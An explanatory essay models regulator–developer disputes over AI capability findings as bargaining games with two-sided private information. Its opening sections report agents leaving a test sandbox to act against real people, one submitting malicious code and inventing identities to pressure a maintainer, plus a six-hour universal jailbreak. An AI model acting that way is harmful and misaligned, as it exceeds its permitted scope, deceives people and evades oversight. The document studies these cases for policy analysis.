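# Bargaining under two-sided private information in disputes over dangerous capability findings

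## Disputes over capability findings and how to write one as a game

A capability finding is a claim, backed by tests, that an AI system can do something dangerous or that people can bypass its safeguards against doing so. Governments can now restrict AI models based on such findings, and the companies that build the models sometimes think a finding is wrong, overstated, or true only in a laboratory set-up. The government and the company can then agree on a restriction or leave the decision to a court or an independent tester. Either way, each side has private information, meaning it knows something about the system or its own position that the other does not. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, includes models of bargaining between such parties. Economists and political scientists built most of these models to explain lawsuits and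 wars, so applying them to a dispute over an AI system takes some care.

A case from the summer of 2026 shows what such disputes can be about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven of them a hacking exercise inside simulated networks and ran it 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, in 10 of those runs an agent (a model working through many steps on its own) left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

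Neither developer's reply challenged the count. OpenAI (2026) answered the same day that the test configurations "did not reflect ordinary deployment". According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Anthropic also replied that the test settings did not match its production models and that the normal layers of protection were off. AISI had already written that it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse for hacking. The parties therefore agreed on nearly every fact, but they had not settled how much 19 actions in a test with safeguards off reveal about the product on sale.

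### Why competent testers disagree

Findings depend heavily on the tester's effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions both came from one of its 35 runs. If one in 35 is the true rate, a tester who makes ten runs has about a 25% chance of seeing the behaviour, and a tester who makes a hundred has about a 94% chance. A clean report from the short test and an alarming one from the long test would both be honest. The amount of expert time also affects what a test finds. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes an AISI test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in which specialists took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards. A team that stopped after five hours might have reported that the safeguards held.

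The task can also provoke the behaviour that the tester finds. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgression. It does not think this explains everything, since some agents misbehaved despite correct instructions. The parties can also disagree afterwards about the conditions of a test. OpenAI's reply also covered an exercise run by Irregular, a security-testing firm, in which a model broke into a real website. OpenAI attributed the open internet connection to a misconfiguration. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said instead that the connection was there for realism and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures.

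A model can also be tested with or without its safeguards. Testing with the filters off measures the underlying capability, which matters if the filters fail or someone steals the model, while testing with them on measures the product. A developer that cites the product and a regulator that cites the underlying capability can both be right, and only a finding about the safeguards connects the two. Such findings quickly become outdated. OpenAI said that it had fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but Transformer reports that AISI was unable to verify the final configuration.

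Scoring requires further judgement. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs.

A finding of danger also depends on a comparison with what people could already do, and testers often leave that baseline unstated. OpenAI stressed that the model in Irregular's exercise appeared to have exploited a basic weakness rather than a previously unknown flaw. If an ordinary intruder with free tools could have done the same, the incident is good evidence of poor containment but weak evidence of a new danger. The comparison is harder when defenders use the model too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that AISI saw complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from end to end. Before the model's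 public release, Mozilla used it to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Whether such a model increases danger overall depends on who gets it first and on how the assessor weighs attacks against repairs.

### What each side knows alone

The developer holds the transcripts, the training records, the model's internals and the exact configuration of the safeguards, and it knows what a restriction would cost it. Anthropic's later review of four break-ins by its own models (separate from the incident that AISI reported) gives an idea of how much evidence a developer holds. The company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. It found the fourth incident while assembling material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It also re-ran models from chosen points in the transcripts with the evidence altered, and examined their internal activations.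 An outsider could hardly do either without the company's help.

The same review overturned Anthropic's first account. In July the company had described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It now thinks the models' reading of the evidence was biased towards carrying on. A developer's private information is richer than anyone else's, but it is still an estimate, so a game that assumes the developer knows the truth overstates the developer's knowledge.

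A regulator may hold its own test results, intelligence material that it cannot show, and reports from several competing developers, and it knows how confident its lawyers are. AISI spotted the stray activity on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3, so for six days it knew something about GPT-5.6 Sol that the company did not. Regulators can also know surprisingly little. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the EU's AI law, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

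A government tester's knowledge can depend on the developer's goodwill. AISI gets its access under voluntary agreements, according to Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026). In September, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Independent testers also work under constraints. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. A modeller who adds a neutral third party to the game should ask who controls what that party sees and publishes.

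### What a regulator can do with a finding

AISI tests models but does not license them. The power to restrict lies elsewhere, and it has changed a good deal in 2026.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. Its quickest instrument is the "is informed" letter, a confidential letter notifying a single company that it now needs a licence for some export. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. In June 2026 the department used one to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then ended that directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

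It is doubtful that the law extends that far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both uses were new. BIS had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it the power over remote access that the letter depends on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its code, so it is hard to call the exchange a release of the technology.

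BIS (2026) announced controls on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which took effect on November 19. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same rule formally removed the listed control on the weights of advanced models, which remained from a Biden-era regulation that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The individual letter, whose legal footing is uncertain, now seems to be the main way to apply export law to a particular model.

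The European Commission has firmer legal authority. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman went further in September and spoke of withdrawing or recalling models "in extreme cases". The Commission has been milder in practice: its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and later put specific questions about the summer's incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg,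 reports that formal proceedings are expected in December or January, while the Commission maintains that it has sent only requests so far.

American states are involved mainly through laws, such as California's, that require developers to publish and report information, and through investigations. Virkkunen said several of these state investigations were already under way.

For a modeller, the main difference between these powers is which player is hurt by delay, even when the finding and the evidence on both sides are the same. After an American letter, the restriction applies at once and the developer loses business every day the dispute continues. After a European request for information, the model stays on sale and the regulator carries the risk.

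### Building the game

Suppose a regulator and a developer disagree over one restriction, such as keeping a model from the general public until its safeguards improve. Let $x$ be the share of the restriction that takes effect, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Values in between represent realistic outcomes, such as access for named partners only, a delay of some weeks, or a block on certain functions. In the simplest version, the regulator's payoff is $x$ and the developer's is $-x$.

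A settlement is an agreed restriction or safeguard that ends the dispute without an outside decision. The costly alternative is a contest, such as a court case or a re-test whose result binds both sides. Write $p$ for the share of the restriction that the contest would impose on average, and $c_R$ and $c_D$ for what it would cost the regulator and the developer. Legal fees are the small part. A developer may lose sales or have to reveal trade secrets; a regulator may lose face, staff time or the cooperation it needs for its next test. The moves come in this order:

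1. Chance determines how dangerous the system is and gives each side its evidence.
2. The regulator demands a share $x$.
3. The developer accepts, and $x$ takes effect, or it refuses.
4. After a refusal the contest imposes its outcome and both sides pay their costs.

Suppose first that nobody has any secrets. The regulator gets $p - c_R$ from the contest, so it prefers any settlement above that. The developer loses $p + c_D$, so it prefers any settlement below that. The terms that suit both make up the settlement range:

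$$p - c_R \le x \le p + c_D$$

If the contest would impose a restriction of 0.5 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, both would accept any term from 0.4 to 0.6. The range is 0.2 wide, which is the combined loss they avoid by settling. If the regulator can make a final offer, the term will be 0.6, and if the developer can, it will be 0.4. The 0.5 can stand for a certain half-restriction or an even chance of full restriction or none, provided both sides care only about averages. If either side dislikes gambling, the even chance makes the range wider.

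On these assumptions nobody should ever fight.

### Why anyone fights

The political scientist James Fearon put this puzzle at the centre of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so there ought to be a bargain that both sides prefer to it, and a good explanation of war has to account for why they don't reach it. His main answers were that each side has private information it has reason to misstate, and that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. He gave less weight to stakes that can't be divided, which also matter little here because staged access makes most releases divisible.

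To see how private information causes problems, suppose the system is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. A contest would reveal which it is and impose 0.8 of the restriction on a dangerous system and 0.2 on a harmless one, so the average is still 0.5. The developer has run an internal test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The result is the developer's signal, a number that summarises one side's private evidence, with a higher signal indicating more danger. The regulator knows that the test exists and how accurate it is, but cannot see the result. It therefore faces two possible types of developer, one with an alarming result and one with a clean result. A type is a possible version of a player, defined by what it knows or how it behaves.

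Bayes' rule gives the odds that a rational person should hold after seeing evidence: take the probability of the evidence together with the hypothesis, and divide it by the probability of the evidence overall. After an alarming result the developer therefore believes the system dangerous with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

and expects the contest to impose 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a clean result the same sum gives 0.32. With a cost of 0.1 for fighting, the developer with the alarming result will accept any demand up to 0.78, and the developer with the clean result any demand up to 0.42. Only two demands are worth the regulator's while.

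| Regulator's demand | Developer with alarming result | Developer with clean result | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | accepts | accepts | 0.42 |
| 0.78 | accepts | refuses; contest follows | 0.50 |

The regulator demands 0.78, and half of all such disputes end in a contest, even though each of those had a settlement range. Against the developer with the clean result, any term between 0.22 and 0.42 would have left both sides better off than the contest did. That developer can't secure such a term just by reporting its result. A developer with an alarming result would also claim a clean one, since it would save 0.36 if the regulator believed it, so the claim alone gives the regulator no information.

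These choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no type gains by acting differently and everyone updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by $c$, the high demand is worth 0.50 to the regulator whatever the value of $c$, and the low demand is worth $0.32 + c$. When $c$ exceeds 0.18, the regulator therefore prefers the low demand and every dispute settles. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is standard in the economics of litigation, where a plaintiff demands a sum without knowing how strong the defendant's case is.

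The high demand in the example works only if the regulator can commit not to lower it after a refusal, which is a questionable assumption. Once the developer has refused 0.78, the regulator can infer that the developer's test came out clean, and it would then much rather take 0.42 than go to a contest worth 0.22 to it. A developer with an alarming result would foresee this and refuse 0.78 as well.

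Commitment problems can also cause a fight when neither side has private information. Suppose a contest today would fix the restriction at 0.5 a year for three years and add a loss of 0.1 for each side, so that the developer would lose 1.6. Suppose also that a new law will strengthen the regulator after the first year, and that a contest fought then would impose 0.9 in each of the two remaining years. The regulator could expect 1.7 from that later contest, net of its own losses from fighting, and would accept no less in a deal. The developer therefore does better to fight now, even if the regulator offers a first year with no restriction. Both would prefer a steady 0.5 a year to the fight, but the regulator cannot commit to leaving the matter closed. Legal powers in this field shift on known dates, as the Commission's did in August 2026, and a new model or a new test can reopen an old finding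 within months.

Writers on litigation add a simpler cause, excessive optimism. If the regulator expects the contest to impose 0.7 and the developer expects 0.3, the regulator will take no less than 0.6 and the developer will concede no more than 0.4. The bargaining range disappears when the gap between the two forecasts is larger than the two costs combined. Fearon was wary of treating optimism as an explanation in its own right. Two rational parties with the same information should make the same forecast, so a lasting gap means either that each has seen different evidence or that at least one of them is reasoning poorly. Exchanging evidence can close the gap in the first case, but it may not help if the cause is poor reasoning, such as pride.

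### Choices that change the answer

The modeller's most consequential decision is what the private information is about. In the example, it was about how dangerous the system is, which drives the contest's outcome for both sides. A contest is worth 0.58 to the regulator against a developer with an alarming result and 0.22 against one with a clean result, and the developers who refuse are exactly those against whom the regulator does badly. Suppose instead that the developer's only secret is its cost of fighting, either 0.1 or 0.4, and everyone knows that the contest would impose 0.5. The contest is then worth 0.4 to the regulator against either developer, and the regulator learns nothing about the system from a refusal. Real disputes involve both kinds of secret. A model with only secret costs leaves out why capability findings are hard to bargain over, which is that each side's willingness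 to settle is evidence about the danger.

A common error is to copy the textbook model of a buyer and a seller. In that model, each side knows what the object is worth to them and wouldn't change their mind on learning the other's figure. If they fail to agree, they simply walk away, whereas a developer and a regulator who fail to agree go to a contest whose outcome depends on what both of them know. The buyer may also value the object less than the seller does, in which case they shouldn't trade. In the dispute above, fighting always wastes something, so some settlement is always better than fighting. A theorem that relies on trade sometimes being pointless therefore needs a new proof before anyone applies it to a regulator.

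Whether the other side can check the evidence matters nearly as much. If a developer with a clean result could prove it without any downside, it would do so and settle at 0.42. The regulator would then take silence to mean an alarming result and demand 0.78, which a developer with an alarming result would accept, so every dispute would settle. This reasoning fails if the developer may never have run the test, since silence is then ambiguous, or if the proof would expose trade secrets or help attackers. In the GPT-5.5 jailbreak case, one side offered evidence that the other could not check. Governments have the same difficulty when their evidence is classified. Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic said in June it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

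The two sides' signals are also correlated, because both sides test the same system. If the regulator runs its own test, again right 80% of the time, a developer with an alarming result should expect the regulator to have one too with probability 0.68. After a clean result, the developer should expect the regulator to have an alarming one with probability 0.32. Drawing the two signals independently, as simple models often do for convenience, is therefore a mistake. How much a second alarming result adds depends on what the tests share. If they share nothing but the system, two alarming results raise the probability of danger to 0.94. If the regulator used the developer's own test kit and inherited its flaws, the second result may add nothing, and the probability stays at 0.8.

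The last modelling choice is the regulator's aim, which modellers tend to overlook. The payoff $x$ describes a regulator who always wants more restriction. Suppose instead that the regulator wants the restriction to match the danger, and its loss is the distance between them. Neither side has private information, and both think 0.8 and 0.2 are equally likely to be the right level. Any settlement between those values misses by 0.3 on average, and any settlement outside them does worse. A contest that finds the truth gives the regulator a loss of only 0.1. The regulator therefore refuses every settlement, so a settlement range does not always exist. For such a regulator, the contest is partly a way to learn, and a quick deal can be worse for the public. Actual regulators probably combine this motive with others. Newsit mentions that formal European proceedings could increase tensions with Washington,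 a drawback for the Commission that is unrelated to any model's danger.

### Existing games of AI regulation

Recent game theory about AI regulation mostly deals with other questions. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The regulator sets minimum levels of safety, the two companies bargain over how to share the revenue, and then each invests. If the minimum binds only the specialist, the general-purpose developer can cut its own spending on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and the finished product can end up less safe than it would be with no rule. The bargaining in this game is between companies and about money, and everyone can observe the safety level.

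In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) model a game in which users decide whether to trust AI, developers decide whether to comply with regulation, and regulators decide whether to enforce it. They had language models play the roles and compared the results with those of standard theory. In their payoff tables, a developer that breaks the rules receives a fixed penalty whenever users adopt its system and the regulator enforces, so the game includes no dispute over whether the system was unsafe. The regulator's motives are more explicit than in most such work: it gains when users adopt AI, pays for enforcement, and earns a reward for catching a violator.

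The game by Landolt and colleagues is the closest in subject. A laboratory with a model that can hack decides how long a head start to give defenders before releasing the model to everyone, weighing the defenders' protection against the drawbacks of delay. But the game has no regulator, and it assumes that attacker and defender can fully observe each other's progress. Landolt and colleagues defend this assumption as a deliberately conservative baseline.

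There appears to be no published game in which a regulator and a developer bargain over a capability finding when each has evidence the other cannot see. Anyone who needs one has to build it from the economics of litigation and conflict. The theorems in that literature were proved for models of lawsuits and wars, so applying them to a capability finding is only as sound as the match between their assumptions and the dispute.

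## One round of settlement talks when both sides hold information

Models of litigation can apply to a capability finding if the regulator replaces the plaintiff, the developer replaces the defendant, a restriction replaces money, and a contest replaces the trial. Most of these models allow one round of talks, and the contest begins if the parties don't settle. The models differ in who proposes the terms and who knows what, and both choices greatly affect how often the parties settle.

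### One informed side

Suppose the regulator's evidence is public and the developer's is private. The regulator's signal $v$ and the developer's signal $u$ are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A contest imposes the average, $(u+v)/2$, and costs each side $c$. We can picture each side as holding half of the relevant evidence, with the contest combining the halves.

The regulator makes one final demand $x$. The developer expects to lose $(u+v)/2 + c$ in a contest, so it accepts any demand up to that amount. Let $w$ be the signal of the developer that is only just willing to accept. If the regulator raises its demand by a small amount $\varepsilon$, it gains $\varepsilon$ from every developer that still accepts, which is a share $1-w$ of them. It also drives away a further share $2\varepsilon$, because $u$ counts for only half of the contest's outcome. Each developer driven away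 costs the regulator $2c$: that developer was indifferent between settling and fighting, so the regulator bears the whole waste of the contest. The best demand balances the gain against the loss:

$$1 - w = 4c$$

The share of disputes that settle is therefore $4c$, and the regulator demands $1/2 + v/2 - c$. When $c = 0.1$, 40% of disputes settle, and a regulator with a signal of 0.5 demands 0.65, which only developers with signals of at least 0.6 accept. On average, a contest imposes 0.4 on the developers that refuse and would have imposed 0.65 on those that settled, so an observer who saw only the contests would underestimate the danger.

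Economists call this screening, because the uninformed side's demand separates informed opponents who accept it from those who refuse. The standard version is Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) describes it as a model in which the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, the plaintiff does not, and a single cutoff divides the cases that settle from those that go to trial.

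Signalling is the reverse arrangement, in which the informed side makes a proposal that itself carries information. In *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1986), the plaintiff knows the true damages and makes a demand, from which the defendant infers the damages. A plaintiff with small damages wants to pass for one with large damages, and the defendant deters this by refusing high demands more often.

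The earlier two-type example shows how this works if the regulator is the side with the secret test. The average contest outcomes are still 0.68 and 0.32, and fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A regulator with a clean result demands 0.42, and the developer accepts. A regulator with an alarming result demands 0.78, and the developer accepts only about 36% of the time. At that rate, a regulator with a clean result gains nothing by bluffing, because it would get 0.78 if the bluff worked and 0.22 if it failed, which averages 0.42. The parties fight in 32% of disputes, all of them cases where the regulator's result was alarming.

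Contests therefore mostly concern the less dangerous systems when the developer holds the private information, and the more dangerous ones when the regulator holds it. In both cases the informed side fights when its evidence favors it. Reinganum and Wilde also found that the rule for who pays the legal costs does not affect how often trials happen, provided that the parties agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning and the plaintiff keeps the whole settlement. A regulator hoping that a loser-pays rule would reduce contests should check whether both conditions hold.

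### Adding the second secret

Klerman and colleagues call the assumption that only one side has private information extreme and unrealistic, because in most lawsuits each party knows something that bears on the result. The same is true of disputes over capability findings. Only a few models give both sides private information, and they do so in quite different ways.

Schweizer used the simplest structure in *Litigation and Settlement under Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1989). Each party receives either good or bad news about the plaintiff's chances, the defendant makes an offer, and the plaintiff accepts it or goes to court. The loser pays both sides' costs. Schweizer found conditions under which the game has an efficient equilibrium, in which every dispute settles, but showed that such equilibria fail several tests of whether the beliefs behind them are reasonable.

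A small example, using the averaging rule from above rather than Schweizer's own payoffs, shows how universal settlement can break down. Suppose each signal is either 0.2 or 0.8, a contest costs each side 0.2, and every developer offers 0.45, which every regulator accepts. A developer with the clean signal has a better case and would like to offer less, but it doesn't because the regulator would take any lower offer as a sign of an alarming result, and a regulator with a high signal would refuse it. That inference is backwards, because a developer with a clean result loses less if its offer fails and so has more reason to risk a low one. Once the regulator reasons this way, it will accept offers well below 0.45, and universal settlement breaks down. Schweizer's earlier paper, *Litigation and Settlement in Sequential Equilibrium*, used a similar test to reduce a large set of equilibria to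 at most three.

*Settlement Negotiations with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) models a dispute in which the plaintiff knows the damages and the defendant knows the probability of being liable. The expected award at trial is the product of the two. This model fits some capability disputes well. A regulator with intelligence about hostile groups may know how much harm a capability would do in their hands, while the developer knows how likely its safeguards are to fail.

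Daughety and Reinganum solved the game twice, once with each side as proposer. In both versions, the proposal fully reveals what the proposer knows. The response reveals much less, because everyone who accepts looks the same. When the plaintiff proposes, plaintiffs with higher damages demand more and go to court more often. All but those with the lowest damages demand more than they would if damages were public, to avoid being mistaken for plaintiffs with lower damages.

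The number of trials generally depends on which side proposes. Suppose the harm lies between 0.5 and 1, the probability of failure lies between 0.4 and 1, all values are equally likely, and a contest costs each side 0.1. Daughety and Reinganum's formulas then give a contest in about 86% of disputes if the regulator proposes and 90% if the developer does. They also proved that, starting from a case in which the order makes no difference, raising the highest possible damages makes it better for the plaintiff to propose, and lowering the lowest possible probability of liability makes it better for the defendant to propose. Roughly, the side whose information is harder to guess should propose, because its proposal then reveals the most.

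### Both sides name terms at once

Letting one side make a final proposal gives that side a great deal of power, often without justification in the real dispute. Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, avoid this by having both sides propose terms simultaneously. The regulator sends a demand $r$ and the developer sends an offer $d$ to a third party or a computer. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they settle halfway between the two. Otherwise, the contest follows. The computer can't split the difference every time, because the regulator would then demand an infinite amount.

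The signals and the contest are as before, except that $v$ is now private too. To find an equilibrium, suppose the developer's offers follow a straight line, $d = \alpha + \beta u$, and consider what the regulator should demand. A demand $r$ succeeds against every developer with a signal of at least $w$, where $w$ is the signal at which the offer exactly equals $r$. Raising the demand slightly improves the terms of each settlement by half the increase. It also loses the marginal developer, from whom the regulator would have received $r$ and now gets the contest instead. At the best demand the two effects cancel:

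$$\frac{1-w}{2} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\,r - \frac{w+v}{2} + c\,\right]$$

Solving for $r$ gives a straight line in $v$ with slope $\beta/(3\beta - 1)$. The two sides are mirror images of each other, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which both lines have the same slope. That requires $3\beta - 1 = 1$, so $\beta = 2/3$. The mirror image also means that a developer with signal $u$ offers 1 minus what a regulator with signal $1-u$ would demand. This fixes the constants:

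$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2c + \tfrac{2}{3}v \qquad\qquad d = -\tfrac{1}{6} + 2c + \tfrac{2}{3}u$$

These are the lines in Friedman and Wittman's first proposition. The offer reaches the demand when

$$u - v \ge 1 - 6c$$

With $c = 0.1$, the two sides therefore settle only if the developer's signal exceeds the regulator's by at least 0.4. If $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.3$, the developer offers 0.567, the regulator demands 0.5, and they settle at 0.533. If both signals are 0.5, the developer offers 0.367, the regulator demands 0.633, and they fight. The contest imposes 0.5 and each side loses 0.1, a loss they could have avoided by agreeing on 0.5.

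Every point in the unit square with $u$ on one side and $v$ on the other is equally likely, so the probability of settlement is the area where the two sides settle. For $c$ up to $1/6$, that area is a right triangle in one corner with two short sides of length $6c$, so the probability is $18c^2$. Only 18% of disputes settle at $c = 0.1$, and half settle at $c = 1/6$. Above $c = 1/6$, the contests form the triangle, with an area of $2(1-3c)^2$, and at $c = 1/3$ every dispute settles.

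The two lines need trimming at the ends, but when $c$ is below 1/6 this doesn't affect the outcome. At $c = 0.1$, no developer offers more than 0.7, so a regulator with a signal above 0.6 will go to the contest whether it demands 0.75 or 0.95. When $c$ exceeds 1/6, the trimming changes the settlement terms. At $c = 0.25$, the formula gives a regulator with a signal of 0 a demand of 0, but every developer will pay at least 0.333, so the regulator should ask for that much. For the same reason, developers cap their offers at the highest demand.

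### Why so few disputes settle

The older account of litigation holds that excessive optimism causes trials. Under that account, 68% of these disputes would settle at $c = 0.1$ if each side took its own signal as its forecast. In Friedman and Wittman's equilibrium, 18% settle, although the parties' information and costs are the same as under the older account.

Part of the gap comes from ordinary hard bargaining. Each side asks for a little more than it would accept, because doing so improves its terms if the deal still goes through. The rest comes from what agreement reveals. A regulator with a signal of 0.3 expects the developer's signal to be 0.5 on average. But its demand of 0.5 succeeds only against developers with signals of at least 0.7, which average 0.85. If the demand succeeds, the regulator learns that its case was stronger than it thought. Auction theorists call this the winner's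 curse, because the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. A regulator that anticipates the effect demands more from the start, and a developer offers less for the same reason.

Making $v$ private while keeping the regulator's single final demand shows how much harm the second secret does by itself. The developer now infers $v$ from the demand, so a regulator with weak evidence is tempted to ask for more than it otherwise would. Daughety and Reinganum's method carries over to this case. The weakest regulator demands what it would have demanded with its evidence public, $x_0 = 1/2 - c$, and stronger regulators demand enough to set themselves apart. Losing a developer at the margin still costs the regulator $2c$, so the balance between gain and loss becomes $1 - w = 2c\,w'(x)$, where $w'(x)$ is the rate at which developers drop out as the demand rises. The solution is

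$$1 - w(x) = 4c\, e^{-(x - x_0)/2c}$$

A regulator with a signal of 0.3 now demands 0.71 instead of 0.55, and only about 9% of developers accept. Averaging over all regulators gives the last row of the table.

| What is private, and how they bargain | Settle if $c = 0.05$ | Settle if $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's signal only; regulator makes a final demand | 20% | 40% |
| Both signals; both name terms at once | 4.5% | 18% |
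| Both signals; regulator makes a final demand | 2% | 7.5% |

With the bargaining procedure held fixed, giving the second side private information too cuts settlement from 40% to 7.5%. The first two rows show a smaller fall, from 40% to 18%, because the procedure also changes between them. Having both sides name terms simultaneously recovers some of the loss, because neither can use a secret demand to impress the other. In this setting, a regulator that can publish its evidence in a form the developer trusts therefore gains far more settlements than one that only changes how it bargains.

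### What the cost of fighting does

When the two sides lose more by fighting, they settle more often, and this can reduce their average total loss. At $c = 0.1$ they together lose 0.2 per fight and fight 82% of the time, for an average loss of 0.164 per dispute. At $c = 0.25$ they together lose 0.5 per fight but fight only an eighth of the time, so the average loss falls to 0.063.

The two sides' costs need not be equal. Friedman and Wittman calculated that when one side's cost rises, that side concedes one and a half times the increase and the other side concedes half of it. Suppose an export-control letter doubles the developer's cost from 0.1 to 0.2 while the regulator's stays at 0.1. Developers then offer 0.15 more. Surprisingly, regulators demand 0.05 less, because a given demand now succeeds against developers with weaker signals, and those at the margin are less attractive to fight.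 The settlement rate rises to about 40%. The terms are still worse for the developer, since the dispute with signals of 0.8 and 0.3 now settles at 0.583 rather than 0.533.

All these figures assume that the regulator proceeds with the contest after the talks fail, even when it would do better to withdraw its finding. A regulator with a signal of 0 learns from the failure that the developer's signal is also low, so it expects the contest to bring it $0.25 - 2.5c$, which is negative when $c$ is above 0.1. At $c = 0.15$, every regulator with a signal below about 0.17 would do better to withdraw. A developer that foresees this would offer less, so the high settlement rates in the upper range of $c$ apply only to a regulator that cannot drop the case, perhaps because a statute obliges it to proceed. Friedman and Wittman point out this limit.

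### Which disputes reach the contest

The public learns how disputes end mainly from the ones that reach a decision. Lee and Klerman (2016) warn that decided court cases are not a random sample, because most cases settle. The models differ on which way this skews the record of past disputes.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the best-known answer in 1984. They argued that close cases go to trial and clear ones settle, so plaintiffs should win about half of all trials. Friedman and Wittman's model supports this only when going to trial is expensive. The table shows how the chance of a contest varies with the restriction the contest would impose.

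| Restriction a contest would impose | Contest if $c = 0.1$ | Contest if $c = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 25% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 83% | 8% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 100% | 0% |

When contests cost little, the clearest cases are the ones that always go to a decision. A contest can impose 0.9 only if both signals are high and therefore similar, but the two sides settle only if the developer's signal is well above the regulator's. When the contest would impose 0.5, the two sides may both have signals of 0.5 and go to a decision, or the developer's signal may be 0.9 and the regulator's 0.1, in which case they settle.

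Disputes settle when each side has bad news about its own position. At $c = 0.1$, the developer's signal averages 0.8 in settled disputes and the regulator's averages 0.2. In contested disputes, the averages are 0.43 and 0.57. Someone who studied only contested disputes would conclude that regulators tend to see more danger than developers, even though the two signals have the same average across all disputes.

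The agreed restriction is also always closer to one half than the one the contest would have imposed. It equals $1/6 + (u+v)/3$, so if the evidence on both sides together justifies a restriction of 0.75, the settlement gives 0.667. Settlements therefore restrict dangerous systems less than the evidence supports, and systems with little danger more.

Klerman and colleagues reach a different conclusion about selection because they describe the evidence differently. In their model, extreme cases settle and close ones go to court. The model has an underlying fact, such as a car's speed, and a legal threshold, such as a limit of 30 miles an hour. Each side observes the fact with some error. If the car was doing 50, both sides will have evidence that it was speeding even if each is off by 5, so they agree about the likely verdict and settle. If it was doing 30, one side may think 35 and the other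 25, and they go to court.

Which account fits better depends on what the contest decides. If a court or tester must decide whether a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as a capability level written into a rule, the speeding case is the better analogy and the contested findings will be the borderline ones. If the court or tester instead weighs both sides' evidence and sets a restriction in proportion to it, Friedman and Wittman's model is closer, and the cost of fighting determines which disputes reach a decision.

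Plaintiffs and defendants need not win equally often, even in close cases. Klerman and colleagues also show that when the plaintiff makes a final offer, a plaintiff with weak evidence demands so little that every defendant accepts, which keeps most of the cases that plaintiffs would lose from reaching trial. If each side's costs are a third of the stakes and the court never errs about which side of the line a case falls on, they calculate that plaintiffs win 68% of trials in one of the game's equilibria. If the defendant makes the offer instead, the result is reversed. A regulator that wins two-thirds of its contested cases may therefore owe its record to having made the final offer, so its win rate is poor evidence that its findings are generally sound.

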